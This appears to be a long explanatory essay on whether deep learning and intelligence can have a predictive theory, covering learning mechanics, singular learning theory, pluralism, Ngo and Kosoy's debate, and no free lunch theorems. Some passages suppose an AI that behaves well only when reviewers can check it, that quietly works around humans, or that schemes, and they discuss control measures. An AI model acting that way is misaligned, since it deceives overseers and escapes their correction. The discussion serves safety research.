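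Learning mechanics is a theory in the sense of laws that predict performance. It does not define intelligence, and Simon and colleagues do not claim that it can rank designs by how friendly they will be. They want to derive its laws from the training equation, which is more ambitious than fitting a formula to results. If they could calculate a scaling law from a dataset and an architecture, a company could compare the capability of two new designs without training small versions of each. They write that no framework can yet do this calculation reliably in realistic settings.

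### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is on its way. One is that mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. In a *deep linear network*, each layer only multiplies and adds, without the nonlinear step that ordinary units apply to their result. Andrew Saxe and others showed in 2014 that, from suitable starting weights, such a network learns the patterns in its data separately. In a network with two layers of weights, the strength $a$ that the network gives to a pattern follows the equation

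$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data. Learning is slow while $a$ is small, then speeds up, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. If two patterns both start at 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 2 at time 1.9, when a pattern of strength 1 is still only 4% learned. The weaker pattern reaches the halfway point at time 3.5. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. There are solvable models of a few kinds of nonlinear network as well, but each covers only part of what real networks do, and nobody has unified them.

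Theorists can also simplify a network by treating it as infinitely large, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a real container of gas. Work on infinitely wide networks, which have unlimited units in each layer, revealed two very different ways of learning. Simon and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment first done by Lénaïc Chizat and others. They train a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with only three. How the large network learns depends on a single number in its design, which multiplies its output. When that number is 0.1, the weights grow and line up with the three directions that the small network uses. When it is 30, the loss still goes down, but the weights barely move and don't line up with those directions. Theorists call the first kind of learning "rich" and the second "lazy".

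Researchers have also found by experiment that some measurements follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the best known, but a more surprising one concerns *sharpness*, which is how strongly the loss curves upwards in its most curved direction. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature $c$, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 15, this factor is −0.5, so the network overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. If $c$ is 25, the factor is −1.5 and every step ends further away. The boundary is at $c = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

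Jeremy Cohen and others trained three architectures to recognise small images, and found that the sharpness climbed to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there, although we might expect training to diverge beyond that point. Later work explained that the sharpness stops rising because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists can now predict the path of the weights closely, which is the kind of result Simon and colleagues want. However, Cohen's networks used the whole dataset at each step, and the theory doesn't yet fully cover the small batches and more complicated update rules used to train large language models.

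Theorists have also made progress on *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose by hand, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Engineers had a rule of thumb that doubling both and taking half as many steps keeps training on nearly the same path. Theorists derived this rule by treating training as smooth motion with random noise added. For training methods that adapt their own step size, the same approach gives a different rule, in which a batch four times as large needs a learning rate only twice as high. Related theory lets engineers tune some settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one.

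The last line of evidence is that very different networks often end up alike. In one study, image generators with different architectures produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language models also become more like those of vision models as the language models improve, though newer research has found that this depends heavily on how you measure similarity. If architecture often makes so little difference, one theory may cover many designs, though they would all still be neural networks.

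### Physics without psychology

Simon and colleagues reply to several reasons for doubting that a theory will come. Researchers have sought one for decades without success, but today's large networks are recent and experiments on them are quick and cheap, so theorists can test ideas much faster than before. Language models may be too complicated to explain from first principles, but theories of their parts can already be useful. The rules for hyperparameters support this reply, since engineers can apply them to a large model without understanding all of it. AI might work out the theory before people do, but Simon and colleagues answer that human experts will probably be involved for some time, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems.

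Simon and colleagues find it harder to answer the objection that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, *mechanistic interpretability* (which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, and they accept that learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology.

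This division of labour is reasonable, but even if a theory of training becomes as successful as Simon and colleagues hope, a company might still be unable to use it to predict which of two designs will have good goals. Similarly, physics constrains everything an animal does, but nobody uses it to predict whether a particular dog will bite. Simon and colleagues suggest that the theory could help indirectly, by giving interpretability researchers exact definitions of the things they look for and explaining why those things form during training.

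### How data could shape a model's values

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) want a theory of training that covers a model's goals. Several of them work at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. They argue that patterns in the training data shape the algorithms that form inside a network, and that these algorithms determine how the network generalises. Most current alignment methods change only the training data. Engineers train a model further on examples of good behaviour, or on people's ratings of its answers, and hope that the right algorithm will form.

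The training data usually don't determine which solution a network learns. Many sets of weights can reach the same low loss, and some of them solve the problem in quite different ways, so they may act differently in a new situation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't establish that a widely used AI system is safe. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI engineers also control the ingredients and can use scaling laws to predict the loss, but they don't know in advance what other properties the system will have.

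Good evidence supports the first link in the chain. Saxe's equation shows how the strength of a pattern in the data determines when a linear network learns it. Small language models follow a similar order: they first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later more complex skills such as matching nested brackets. But the data don't determine the structure on their own. In the experiment with 200 units, changing one multiplier changed the structure that formed inside the network, even though the data and architecture stayed the same. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, the system's behaviour also affects what data it gets.

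The link from structure to behaviour in new situations is weaker. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that a little further training can undo a model's safety training, and take this as a sign that safety training makes only shallow changes. That is plausible, but other explanations would also fit. The researchers acknowledge that the connection between internal structure and generalisation still needs a mathematical account.

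They worry most about shortcuts. Suppose a company trains a system on a constitution and thousands of pages of detailed rules, which together single out one ideal way to behave. A simpler strategy may comply with the rules in nearly every training example without adopting their purpose. That strategy would have a slightly higher loss, but a learner that favours simplicity might learn it anyway. In another of their examples, an AI system learns from its data that people are comparatively bad at making decisions, and might then quietly work around them without openly disobeying.

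### When a learner prefers the less accurate solution

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, makes the worry about shortcuts precise. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, presents singular learning theory as the likely basis for a useful theory of deep learning, on the grounds that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions.

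Most of Watanabe's results are about Bayesian learners, which update probabilities as AIXI does, but over possible sets of weights instead of environments. The total probability around a particular solution depends on how well the solution fits the data, and also on how many nearby sets of weights do almost as well. Watanabe's formula combines the two. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$F=nL+\lambda\log n$$

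where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the loss per example and $\lambda$ is the solution's effective complexity, or *local learning coefficient*. If you can change many of the weights without doing much harm, the solution lies in a broad, flat region and $\lambda$ is low. $F$ is called the free energy, though it measures something different from the free energy in Friston's principle as applied to a living thing. The lower a solution's $F$, the more probable it is.

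Suppose a network has two solutions. Solution A is simple, with a loss of 0.101 and $\lambda=10$. Solution B is slightly more accurate but much more complex, with a loss of 0.100 and $\lambda=100$.

| Examples | $F$ for A | $F$ for B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,215 | 11,151 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 101,138 | 101,382 | A |
| 2,000,000 | 202,145 | 201,451 | B |

The learner selects A at first because B's complexity carries a large penalty. But the penalty for A's extra errors grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for B's complexity grows only with $\log n$, so the learner eventually switches to B. The two penalties are equal when $0.001n=90\log n$, at about 1.26 million examples.

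The change is also abrupt. The difference between the two values of $F$ is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds go from 150 to 1 in favour of A to 150 to 1 in favour of B within about 11,000 examples, which is less than 1% of the data the learner has seen by then.

Now suppose that A and B behave almost identically on the training data and in every test the company runs. A has learned to do whatever its reviewers will approve of, and B has learned to do what the instructions intend. They behave differently only when a reviewer can't check the work. A company that stops at a million examples gets A, even though B fits its data best. Adding more varied examples of cases where A and B differ would help by increasing A's loss, but the company would have to know what those cases are.

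A could also be the solution the company wants. If the company tests its system after a million examples, finds nothing wrong and trains it on another million, the test results may no longer apply to the final system. The company could hardly tell from the loss, which changes by only 0.001.

But ordinary training is not Bayesian. It follows one path through the space of weights, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily reach the most probable solution. Their most direct evidence that the formula is relevant to ordinary training is a 2025 study by Liam Carroll and others. Carroll's team trained transformers on *in-context linear regression*, in which the network sees some pairs of numbers that follow a hidden rule and has to predict the next one. One solution also works for new rules, and another memorises the rules in the training data. During training, the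 networks first approached the general solution, which had a lower estimated $\lambda$, and then moved to the memorising one. The formula predicts this order if more training steps have a similar effect to more examples.

In that experiment, the simple solution was the one that generalised well. The formula can therefore help explain why a network moves from one solution to another, but we can't tell from simplicity alone which solution is safe. The task was also much simpler than any in which a model could have values. Other studies have used singular learning theory to follow how structure develops in small language models. This work supports using the theory to guide research, but it does not establish that the formula holds for large models.

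A designer would also struggle to use the formula before building anything, because $\lambda$ depends on the data as well as the network, and researchers estimate it around a solution they already have. The formula can compare A with B once somebody has found them, but it doesn't list the solutions a new design might reach.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that AI has come so far without this theory that we may not need it. Engineers first built steam engines by tinkering. As they pushed the engines to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and making the engines safe took a better understanding of thermodynamics. This is a fair precedent for wanting a theory, but it doesn't show whether one will arrive in time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also admit that the degree of understanding that safety requires may be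 out of reach.

### Doubts about usefulness

Many AI researchers had already lost faith in deep learning theory by the time Simon and colleagues published. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a LessWrong post, traces much of the pessimism to a 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and others, who found that ordinary networks can learn to match images with completely random labels. Random labels contain no pattern that generalises, so neither a network's fit to its training data nor a limit on which functions its architecture can fit explains why the same kind of network generalises well when the labels are real.

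*Quick Paper Review* (2026), written just before that post by the same person, reviews the case for learning mechanics. It argues that Simon and colleagues made a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be useful or broad. It says theorists have mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and that the one notable practical success is the rules for scaling hyperparameters. It argues that even those rules can come from experiments or simple toy models. It also reports that engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind wasn't useful for language models.

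His point about toy models is weaker than it looks, because solving simplified networks is the first kind of evidence on Simon and colleagues' list. A rule derived from a toy model is therefore a success for their approach. But his complaint about breadth is strong. Learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a finished system. Three days later, after reading more of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks, he partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026). He found parts of that work much more interesting than he had expected, though he didn't go as far as calling them useful.

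A commenter on the review drew a different lesson, arguing that the theory is already impressive but has hardly connected with the most advanced language models, so the important complexity is probably in the data and we need a theory of data. People can see that writing code in Ruby is more like writing it in Python than like designing a jet turbine, but there is no obvious way to work this out from only a formula for the loss on each task. These similarities matter for predicting what a model will learn from one task about another.

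The reviewer replied that deep learning theory was also sophisticated in 2016, and that its failure then had shown that a theory must take account of what the network is learning. He pointed out that simple models of how networks store many features at once, which use little advanced mathematics, have led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses. He also asked why a theory of data should succeed where a theory of learning had failed. A rock learns nothing from any dataset, so generalisation depends on the learner as well as the data.

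He is right that the failure of one theory doesn't show that another will work. One better reason for studying data is that image generators with different architectures produced the same pictures. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, and they count it as part of their own project, along with a theory of how networks learn from data.

Researchers have made a start. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, survey the theory of language models, which they find fragmented and far behind the engineering. They describe "data mixing laws", which predict the loss on one kind of text from the mixture of sources in the training data:

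$$L=c+k\exp\Big(\sum_j t_j r_j\Big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of the data that comes from source $j$, and researchers fit the other numbers by training small models. Suppose for computer code $c=1$, $k=2$, and $t$ is −2 for code and 0 for ordinary web pages. The predicted loss on code is then 2.64 with 10% code in the mixture and 1.74 with 50%. A company can use such a law to compare mixtures it has never tried. But the law takes "code" and "web pages" as given and doesn't describe what they have in common. It also predicts only the loss, which was almost the same for solutions A and B.

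The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants learning theory to predict much more than the loss. In *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, the institute asks which choices of architecture and training method make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive. It also asks whether researchers could forecast during training that a model is about to start scheming, early enough to intervene, and whether measurements of $\lambda$ can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. AISI wants a limit on how quickly a model can forget its safety training during further training, and says it knows of no earlier work on that problem. It also lists Kosoy's agenda, and asks for versions of her guarantees that apply to agents able to run on the largest computers we have.

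## The case for many theories, each tied to a kind of system

Learning mechanics and Kosoy's mathematics both depend on a few principles that cover many systems. Other researchers doubt that such principles exist, or that they would explain much about any particular system. They see intelligence as a large collection of methods that work for different reasons, so a designer might need one theory for language models, another for robots, and a new one for the next kind of system.

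### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, started out with a machine that imitated the brain's web of nerves and learned from its mistakes, according to the Academy of Achievement. He wrote about it in 1952. By the early 1970s, he and Seymour Papert were working on a very different idea, that intelligence can't come from a single mechanism because different tasks require fundamentally different ones.

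Minsky developed this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes the mind as a society of *agents*, each too simple to count as intelligent. Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* compares an agent to a simple subroutine. One agent might only check whether a hand is empty, and another might only close the hand. Neither understands anything, but enough such agents, connected in the right way, could build a tower of blocks.

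In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end of the book, Minsky writes that "there is no trick" that makes us intelligent. He thinks the power of intelligence comes from the diversity of our methods. He is impressed that people can go through a lifetime without a serious mistake, such as using a window instead of a door. In the book's *Prologue*, he regrets that he can't set out his ideas in a neat order, but he attributes this mostly to the mind itself, since much of its power seems to come from the messy ways its agents connect.

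Minsky's evidence came largely from human minds, which evolution put together piece by piece. Other minds may not have to be like that. Soares makes this point with flight. Before aeroplanes, birds were the only large flying things people knew, but planes turned out to be simpler than birds in many ways, as well as faster and able to carry more. Language models are also a problem for Minsky's view, because engineers used one architecture and, at first, one training objective for translation, arithmetic and writing code, instead of building a separate mechanism for each.

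However, training may have produced many different mechanisms inside the weights. In that case, Minsky could be wrong about how to build a capable system but right that the finished system is made up of many mechanisms. A company could use a single theory of training to predict roughly how capable its system will be, but it might have to study the mechanisms separately to predict what the system will do.

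### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson came to a similar view through the history of technology. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it far outpaced the rest of the world. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much depended on whether capability comes from a few deep insights, which could fit into a theory and which a small team might find, or from thousands of small improvements, which would be much harder to predict or for one team to find alone.

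Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw as early as 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build better ones still. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team didn't pull far ahead of everyone else, as it should have if a few key insights were enough. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because he thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

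He later applied this to intelligence in an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said academics often reduce a subject to a simple essence, but organisms and industries improve through lots of little things. He expected intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had replied that Engelbart's case differed from the evolution of human brains. He put more weight on how quickly a system's output can improve the system itself, and thought this helped explain why humans took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

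They also disagreed about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by manually entering facts. To record that Bob is an engineer, someone links a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineer, and a program draws conclusions from millions of such entries. Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, thought AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and liked the conclusion that researchers overrate architecture.

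Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. To test what a program knows, he proposed replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but Yudkowsky argued that nothing else in it would amount to knowledge of the real world. He also expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

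A 2023 LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, compares these views with later events. It says Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which language models have far surpassed without using its facts. It says Hanson was right about computing power. AlexNet, the image recogniser that started the deep learning boom in 2012, mattered mostly because its creators ran it on graphics chips and could make it much bigger. It also credits Hanson with predicting that AI architectures would become more alike, as they did when much of the field adopted the transformer.

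One commenter disputed these verdicts, arguing that researchers in 2008 would have made more progress with the paper that introduced the transformer than with a shipment of modern chips. The post described it as hard to say who was right about the importance of human knowledge. Another commenter would have given that point to Hanson, because the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating human experts.

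That seems right, but it helps the case for many theories less than it might appear to. Language models get their knowledge from a huge amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest, but they learn it through a general procedure. This is a reason to want a theory of data, but a single theory of data might apply to every network. Hanson's successful prediction about architectures is even more awkward for pluralists, because if very different tasks call for fundamentally different mechanisms, it is surprising that engineers keep choosing the same design.

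### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

Richard Ngo gave the best-known version of the argument in 2018, when he described a mindset he called "realism about rationality". He compared intelligence with two other properties. The first was momentum, which physicists can define exactly:

$$p=mv$$

Here $m$ is an object's mass and $v$ is its velocity. If a 2 kg cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it, the pair will move at 2 metres per second, whatever the carts are made of.

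The other property was evolutionary fitness, roughly an organism's expected number of descendants. Biology makes little sense without this concept, but no biologist can write a simple equation for fitness in terms of more basic traits. A white coat, for example, may help a hare in snow but get it killed in a brown field. Ngo thinks we have excellent reasons to believe no such equation exists, because it would have to describe more or less the whole organism and its environment.

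Ngo thinks intelligence is more like fitness. Human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that we have built. He admits that people can think about many things evolution never prepared them for, which is some evidence for a general principle. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't make fitness easier to put into an equation.

Ngo said he was mainly explaining his position, not proving it, and the comparison was loose enough that people disagreed about what it meant. He later clarified that researchers can learn how something works without knowing what it is. For example, they had laws relating voltage, current and resistance before they knew that an electric current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Ngo accepted that we might eventually find out what intelligence is in a similar sense, but he was doubtful about starting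 from perfect rationality. By 2020 he thought the core disagreement was over how much we can learn about the AI systems we are worried about by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence.

Imagining a limiting case sometimes helps, as when Einstein imagined moving at ever higher speeds. But Ngo doubted that biologists could have discovered evolution by imagining a perfectly fit organism. Such an organism might live forever or have infinitely many children, though "perfectly fit" is hard to define when organisms live in such different environments.

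Leike and Hutter's theorems about bad reference machines give considerable support to this version of the argument. They suggest that what counts as perfect intelligence depends on which environments we give the most weight. But the theorems are about AIXI and don't show that every theory of agents has this problem. Kosoy's regret bounds, for example, compare an agent with the best policy for the environment it is actually in, so they don't need one ideal agent for all environments.

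Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. He pointed to work on agents that have limited time to think and get better at reasoning over time. He also thought the old theory was a good place to start, because probability theory began with gambling and now helps people with all kinds of decisions. Ngo answered that if the starting point is incoherent, making it more realistic may not help much.

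### What a theory of evolution is good for

Demski agreed with Ngo that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't think this made a theory of it less worth having. Biologists can't calculate a hare's fitness from its traits, but they still needed the theory of evolution to explain what different animals have in common. He compared people who dismiss theoretical work on agents to biologists who say they don't need to know about evolution.

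He wanted a theory that could predict roughly what an agent would do before anyone built or ran it, though he did not expect it to predict exactly what a learning system would learn from a complicated problem. This is close to what a designer needs. The example of evolution suggests that a theory can be useful without a simple formula for everything in it, but biologists mostly use evolution to explain organisms that already exist. Given a description of an island, they would have trouble predicting which new species will live there in a million years.

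Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought a theory as imprecise as Demski's would not be enough. He compared theories to the layers of a computer system. Someone who writes `x + y` in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the electronics underneath. Because each layer is so reliable, engineers can stack many of them to build a search engine that nobody could explain in terms of logic gates alone.

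A less precise theory can support conclusions that follow from it directly. For example, evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, because resistant bacteria are the ones that survive. But Shah argued that people can't build much further on a conclusion like this. MIRI's theory would have to change how people do machine learning, and that change would have to result in safe AI. He thought this was too many steps for a less precise theory.

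Precision matters because errors compound over the steps of an argument. If an argument has five steps with independent errors, and each step is 99.9% reliable, the whole argument holds with a probability of 99.5%. If each step is only 90% reliable, the probability falls to 59%, which would be far too low for a company deciding whether to run a dangerous system.

But steps don't have to be perfect if a design allows for errors. Daniel Filan, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. He also said that theories of management and liberal government, though very imprecise, have helped people build better companies and countries. Shah agreed that the government example would be impressive if true, but he counted both management and government as cases where people build directly on a theory. On the transistors, he replied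 that engineers need to know how large the errors can be. He doubted that a theory of rationality would provide useful limits on them, noting that theories of deep learning mostly didn't.

Demski also answered with an example from computer security. An engineer can have high confidence that a system is secure without an exact model of every attacker, if the argument for its security makes few assumptions and each is very likely to be true. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a vague theory of rationality makes such assumptions hard even to state.

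Shah's argument gives a good reason to prefer theories that are close to the systems they describe, though he claimed only weak confidence in it and it doesn't show that a precise theory is impossible. He thought rough ideas about machine learning could be useful for safety because researchers can apply them directly to existing systems. This may be the best practical argument for having many theories, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is ultimately one thing.

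### Exact theories and messy organisms

Kosoy objected to Ngo's comparison itself. No simple equation describes the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets could predict which continent shapes are possible and which are likely. She thinks the same is true of intelligence. An abstract theory would cover the whole range of possible minds, of which the human brain is one rather arbitrary example, full of accidents of evolution. Biologists already have exact mathematical models of evolution, though no equation describes a particular bird.

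Ngo replied that engineers want to build better birds, and an abstract theory of evolution doesn't help them much with that. It can predict that species evolve faster when predators are around. He expected a theory of intelligence to offer similar conclusions, such as that agents achieve less when others oppose them. Such conclusions are true but not very useful for making an AI system safe.

Kosoy preferred the example of a car. Engineers could try to make cars safe by trial and error, but if a design explodes only very rarely, they may never see an explosion in testing. They need chemistry and thermodynamics to rule it out. She also pointed to cryptography. People wrote in code for thousands of years without much theory, and in the 1960s the subject might have seemed too messy to have one. Today cryptographers can show that many protocols are secure if a few well-studied mathematical conjectures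 are true.

Another commenter suggested that the best algorithms for thinking may be too complicated to prove anything about, if they resemble the algorithms for multiplying two large tables of numbers. For tables with $n$ rows and columns, the simplest method takes about $n^3$ steps. Other methods take about $n^{2.8}$ or $n^{2.4}$ steps, but they are more complicated, and the fastest is the most complicated. Kosoy expected that mathematicians would either find a best method simple enough to understand, or prove that better methods keep getting more complicated without end. Either result would be part of a theory, but the second wouldn't help a designer much, because it would mean that no simple description covers the best designs.

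Kosoy is right that a messy organism can fall under an exact theory, so Ngo can't rule out a general theory of intelligence just by pointing to how messy brains are. But a company choosing between two designs needs to know about the details of those two systems. A general theory would be enough only if it ruled out every dangerous variation in those details, or if the company could build a system to fit the theory. Cryptographers can build to fit their theory because they can choose protocols that they know how to analyse. Kosoy plans to do the same for AI, but the companies that train large neural networks chose them because they worked.

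### Alien minds and unreadable networks

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. They can't assume that a system that gives the same answer as a person reached it in the same way. Her example is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around him.

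Mitchell suggests adapting to AI the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals. This doesn't fit the strictest kind of pluralism, which holds that comparisons between minds are meaningless. The horse Clever Hans was exposed by an experiment in which the questioner didn't know the answer, and the same sort of experiment can work on a child or a language model. Even if there are many kinds of mind, there may still be general methods for finding out how they work.

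The technology writer Kevin Kelly expects people to build thousands of kinds of mind, some for mathematical proofs, some for robots and some for managing the climate. But in *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) he hopes one theory will cover them all. He complains that we don't know how to measure intelligence, whether it has one dimension or many, or what smallest thing could produce it. With a theory, researchers could tell whether an approach is any good before someone spends $100 million on training. He thinks alignment may well require a theory too. He admits there might be no general theory, if intelligence turns out to be as messy as life.

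Kelly's hope is reasonable, since a single theory, thermodynamics, covers many kinds of engine. Variety alone is therefore weak evidence for pluralism. Pluralists need to show that different kinds of mind have nothing important in common, which is much harder than showing that minds vary.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that no useful theory can cover even a single trained network. He says engineers trust a device because they have a theory, supported by tests, that predicts its output for any input. We trust a pocket calculator, for example, because we understand its method. To show what happens without such a theory, he describes a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program gets 120 multiplications right, we know only that those 120 entries are correct, and the next one might be wrong.

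Worden thinks a large neural network is like this table. The only complete theory of it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from the list is to run the network. More training doesn't help, because it leaves at least as much to describe. He says a tractable theory of such a network is impossible, not merely undiscovered.

Worden is too pessimistic about tests. If a company picks 120 test cases at random from the inputs people will really use, and its program passes them all, the company can be 95% confident that the program fails less than about 2.5% of the time. This holds even if nobody understands the program. But the company would need about three million successful tests to be equally confident that the program fails less than once in a million times. And the result would no longer apply if people started using the program differently, or if an attacker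 went looking for its mistakes. Worden's worry is therefore justified for rare disasters and new situations, which matter most for safety.

Worden's argument doesn't support his claim that no theory is possible. Learning mechanics already describes some regularities in how networks train, and it does so without listing the weights. A network, unlike a table of unrelated facts, might also have learned a method that researchers could recognise. But the regularities found so far mostly concern training and average error. They don't predict what a large network will do with each new input, so Worden is right that engineers currently lack the kind of theory he describes.

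### When every adaptation counts as intelligent

Pluralists also have to explain what their theories would be about if every creature that survives counts as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest looking at how efficient a system is in its environment and how innovative it is compared with others, as well as how dangerous it is to other agents. They call these criteria *relational* because they apply only to a particular set of agents.

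Asking how dangerous a system is, rather than how intelligent it is, makes sense for someone who wants to keep people safe. A virus can be very dangerous without being intelligent in any ordinary sense, and a company can ask how dangerous its system is without settling what intelligence is. But this approach also weakens the claim that we can't compare systems. A chess program and a language model may have nothing in common inside, but both affect the same people, so we can ask which is more dangerous to us.

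Taken literally, the strictest form of pluralism would rule out theories of particular kinds of system as well as a unified theory. Oldenburg and colleagues explain that, on this view, a fair comparison has to account for the exact agent and its exact environment, so a system can be compared only with itself. What engineers learned about one language model then wouldn't apply to the next version, or even to the same model with a different group of users. To have any theories at all, pluralists need to say which systems are similar enough to share one.

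It isn't obvious how to divide systems into kinds. Much of an octopus's neural processing happens in its arms, and pluralists use this to argue that intelligence belongs to a whole body in its environment rather than to a central algorithm. It is also unclear whether a language model that answers questions in a chat window is the same kind of system when it controls other programs for hours. A theory based on architecture would group the two uses together, but a safety engineer would probably want to treat them separately.

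### Evaluating each system and each use

On a pluralist view, safety researchers would use separate tests for separate abilities, such as understanding what other people believe or adapting to local social norms, and wouldn't combine the results into a single score for intelligence. Hospitals, schools and makers of self-driving cars would each need their own safety measures rather than one shared method of alignment. Oldenburg and colleagues say pluralists also tend to prioritize harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, over the risk of superintelligence.

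The same disagreement affects regulation. Realists tend to favour rules that depend on how capable a system is, whatever people use it for. Pluralists prefer rules for each application. Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example because it sorts risks by how people use a system, though the final version also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Worden's version of this approach starts with the whole system. If engineers can't predict what a network will do, they can surround it with controls they do understand, and show that nothing it does will cause serious harm. His model is the steam locomotive, which is complicated but almost always stays on its rails, so its engineers don't have to consider what would happen if it drove across a beach. Similarly, a network that suggests ideas to a competent scientist may be safe if the scientist checks everything,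 even though it would be dangerous if it could act on its ideas.

With this approach, engineers can start now, without waiting for a theory of intelligence. It works best for systems with a narrow job. A company that sells one general-purpose model for fifty purposes would need fifty separate safety arguments, and might have to redo them all whenever it changed the model. People would also find new uses that nobody had anticipated. And an AI agent that can write and run its own programs has no limits comparable to a train's rails unless somebody builds them.

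Worden proposes doing this with a *world model*, a program that predicts the consequences of each proposed action and blocks the harmful ones. He wants engineers to build it with conventional software or explicit symbols so that they can prove things about it. However, he recognises that most applications affect people as well as physical objects, so the world model would have to predict how people think and behave. Engineers would then need a tractable theory of human minds to control a network they have no theory for.

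## Is capability one quantity across different systems?

Pluralists doubt that capability is a single quantity. If they are right, nobody could rank all designs in one order, because a design that beat another at some tasks would lose to it at others. Mathematicians have proved this for the case where every conceivable problem counts equally. But when researchers test today's language models on very different tasks, the scores correlate so strongly that one number per model predicts most of them.

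### No learner wins on every problem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all programs that learn from labelled examples do equally well on average over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved the same about programs that search for the best solution to a problem. These results are known as the *no free lunch theorems*.

The smallest example has two questions that a program has never seen, each with the answer yes or no. There are four possible sets of correct answers:

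| Correct answers | Score for guessing yes, yes | Score for guessing yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 100% | 50% |
| yes, no | 50% | 100% |
| no, yes | 50% | 0% |
| no, no | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The other two guesses also average 50%. Training doesn't help. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains why, using the example of a statistician who starts by giving every possible function the same probability. The data rule out some functions, but the rest stay equally probable, and together they give every combination of answers to the unseen questions.

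Now suppose that all the earlier answers were yes, and that in the real world this makes "yes, yes" 70% likely and each of the other sets 10% likely. Guessing "yes, yes" then scores 80% on average, compared with 20% for "no, no". Wolpert and Macready show that a method's average performance always depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to be used on.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that the theorems can't be dismissed just because real problems aren't all equally likely. That unevenness can also hurt a learner. If "no, no" were the likely answer, guessing "yes, yes" would score only 20%. Anyone who prefers a particular learner has to argue that the world is uneven in a way that favors it. Even ordinary testing depends on such an assumption. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tries several methods on data held back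 from training and then chooses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who chooses the best.

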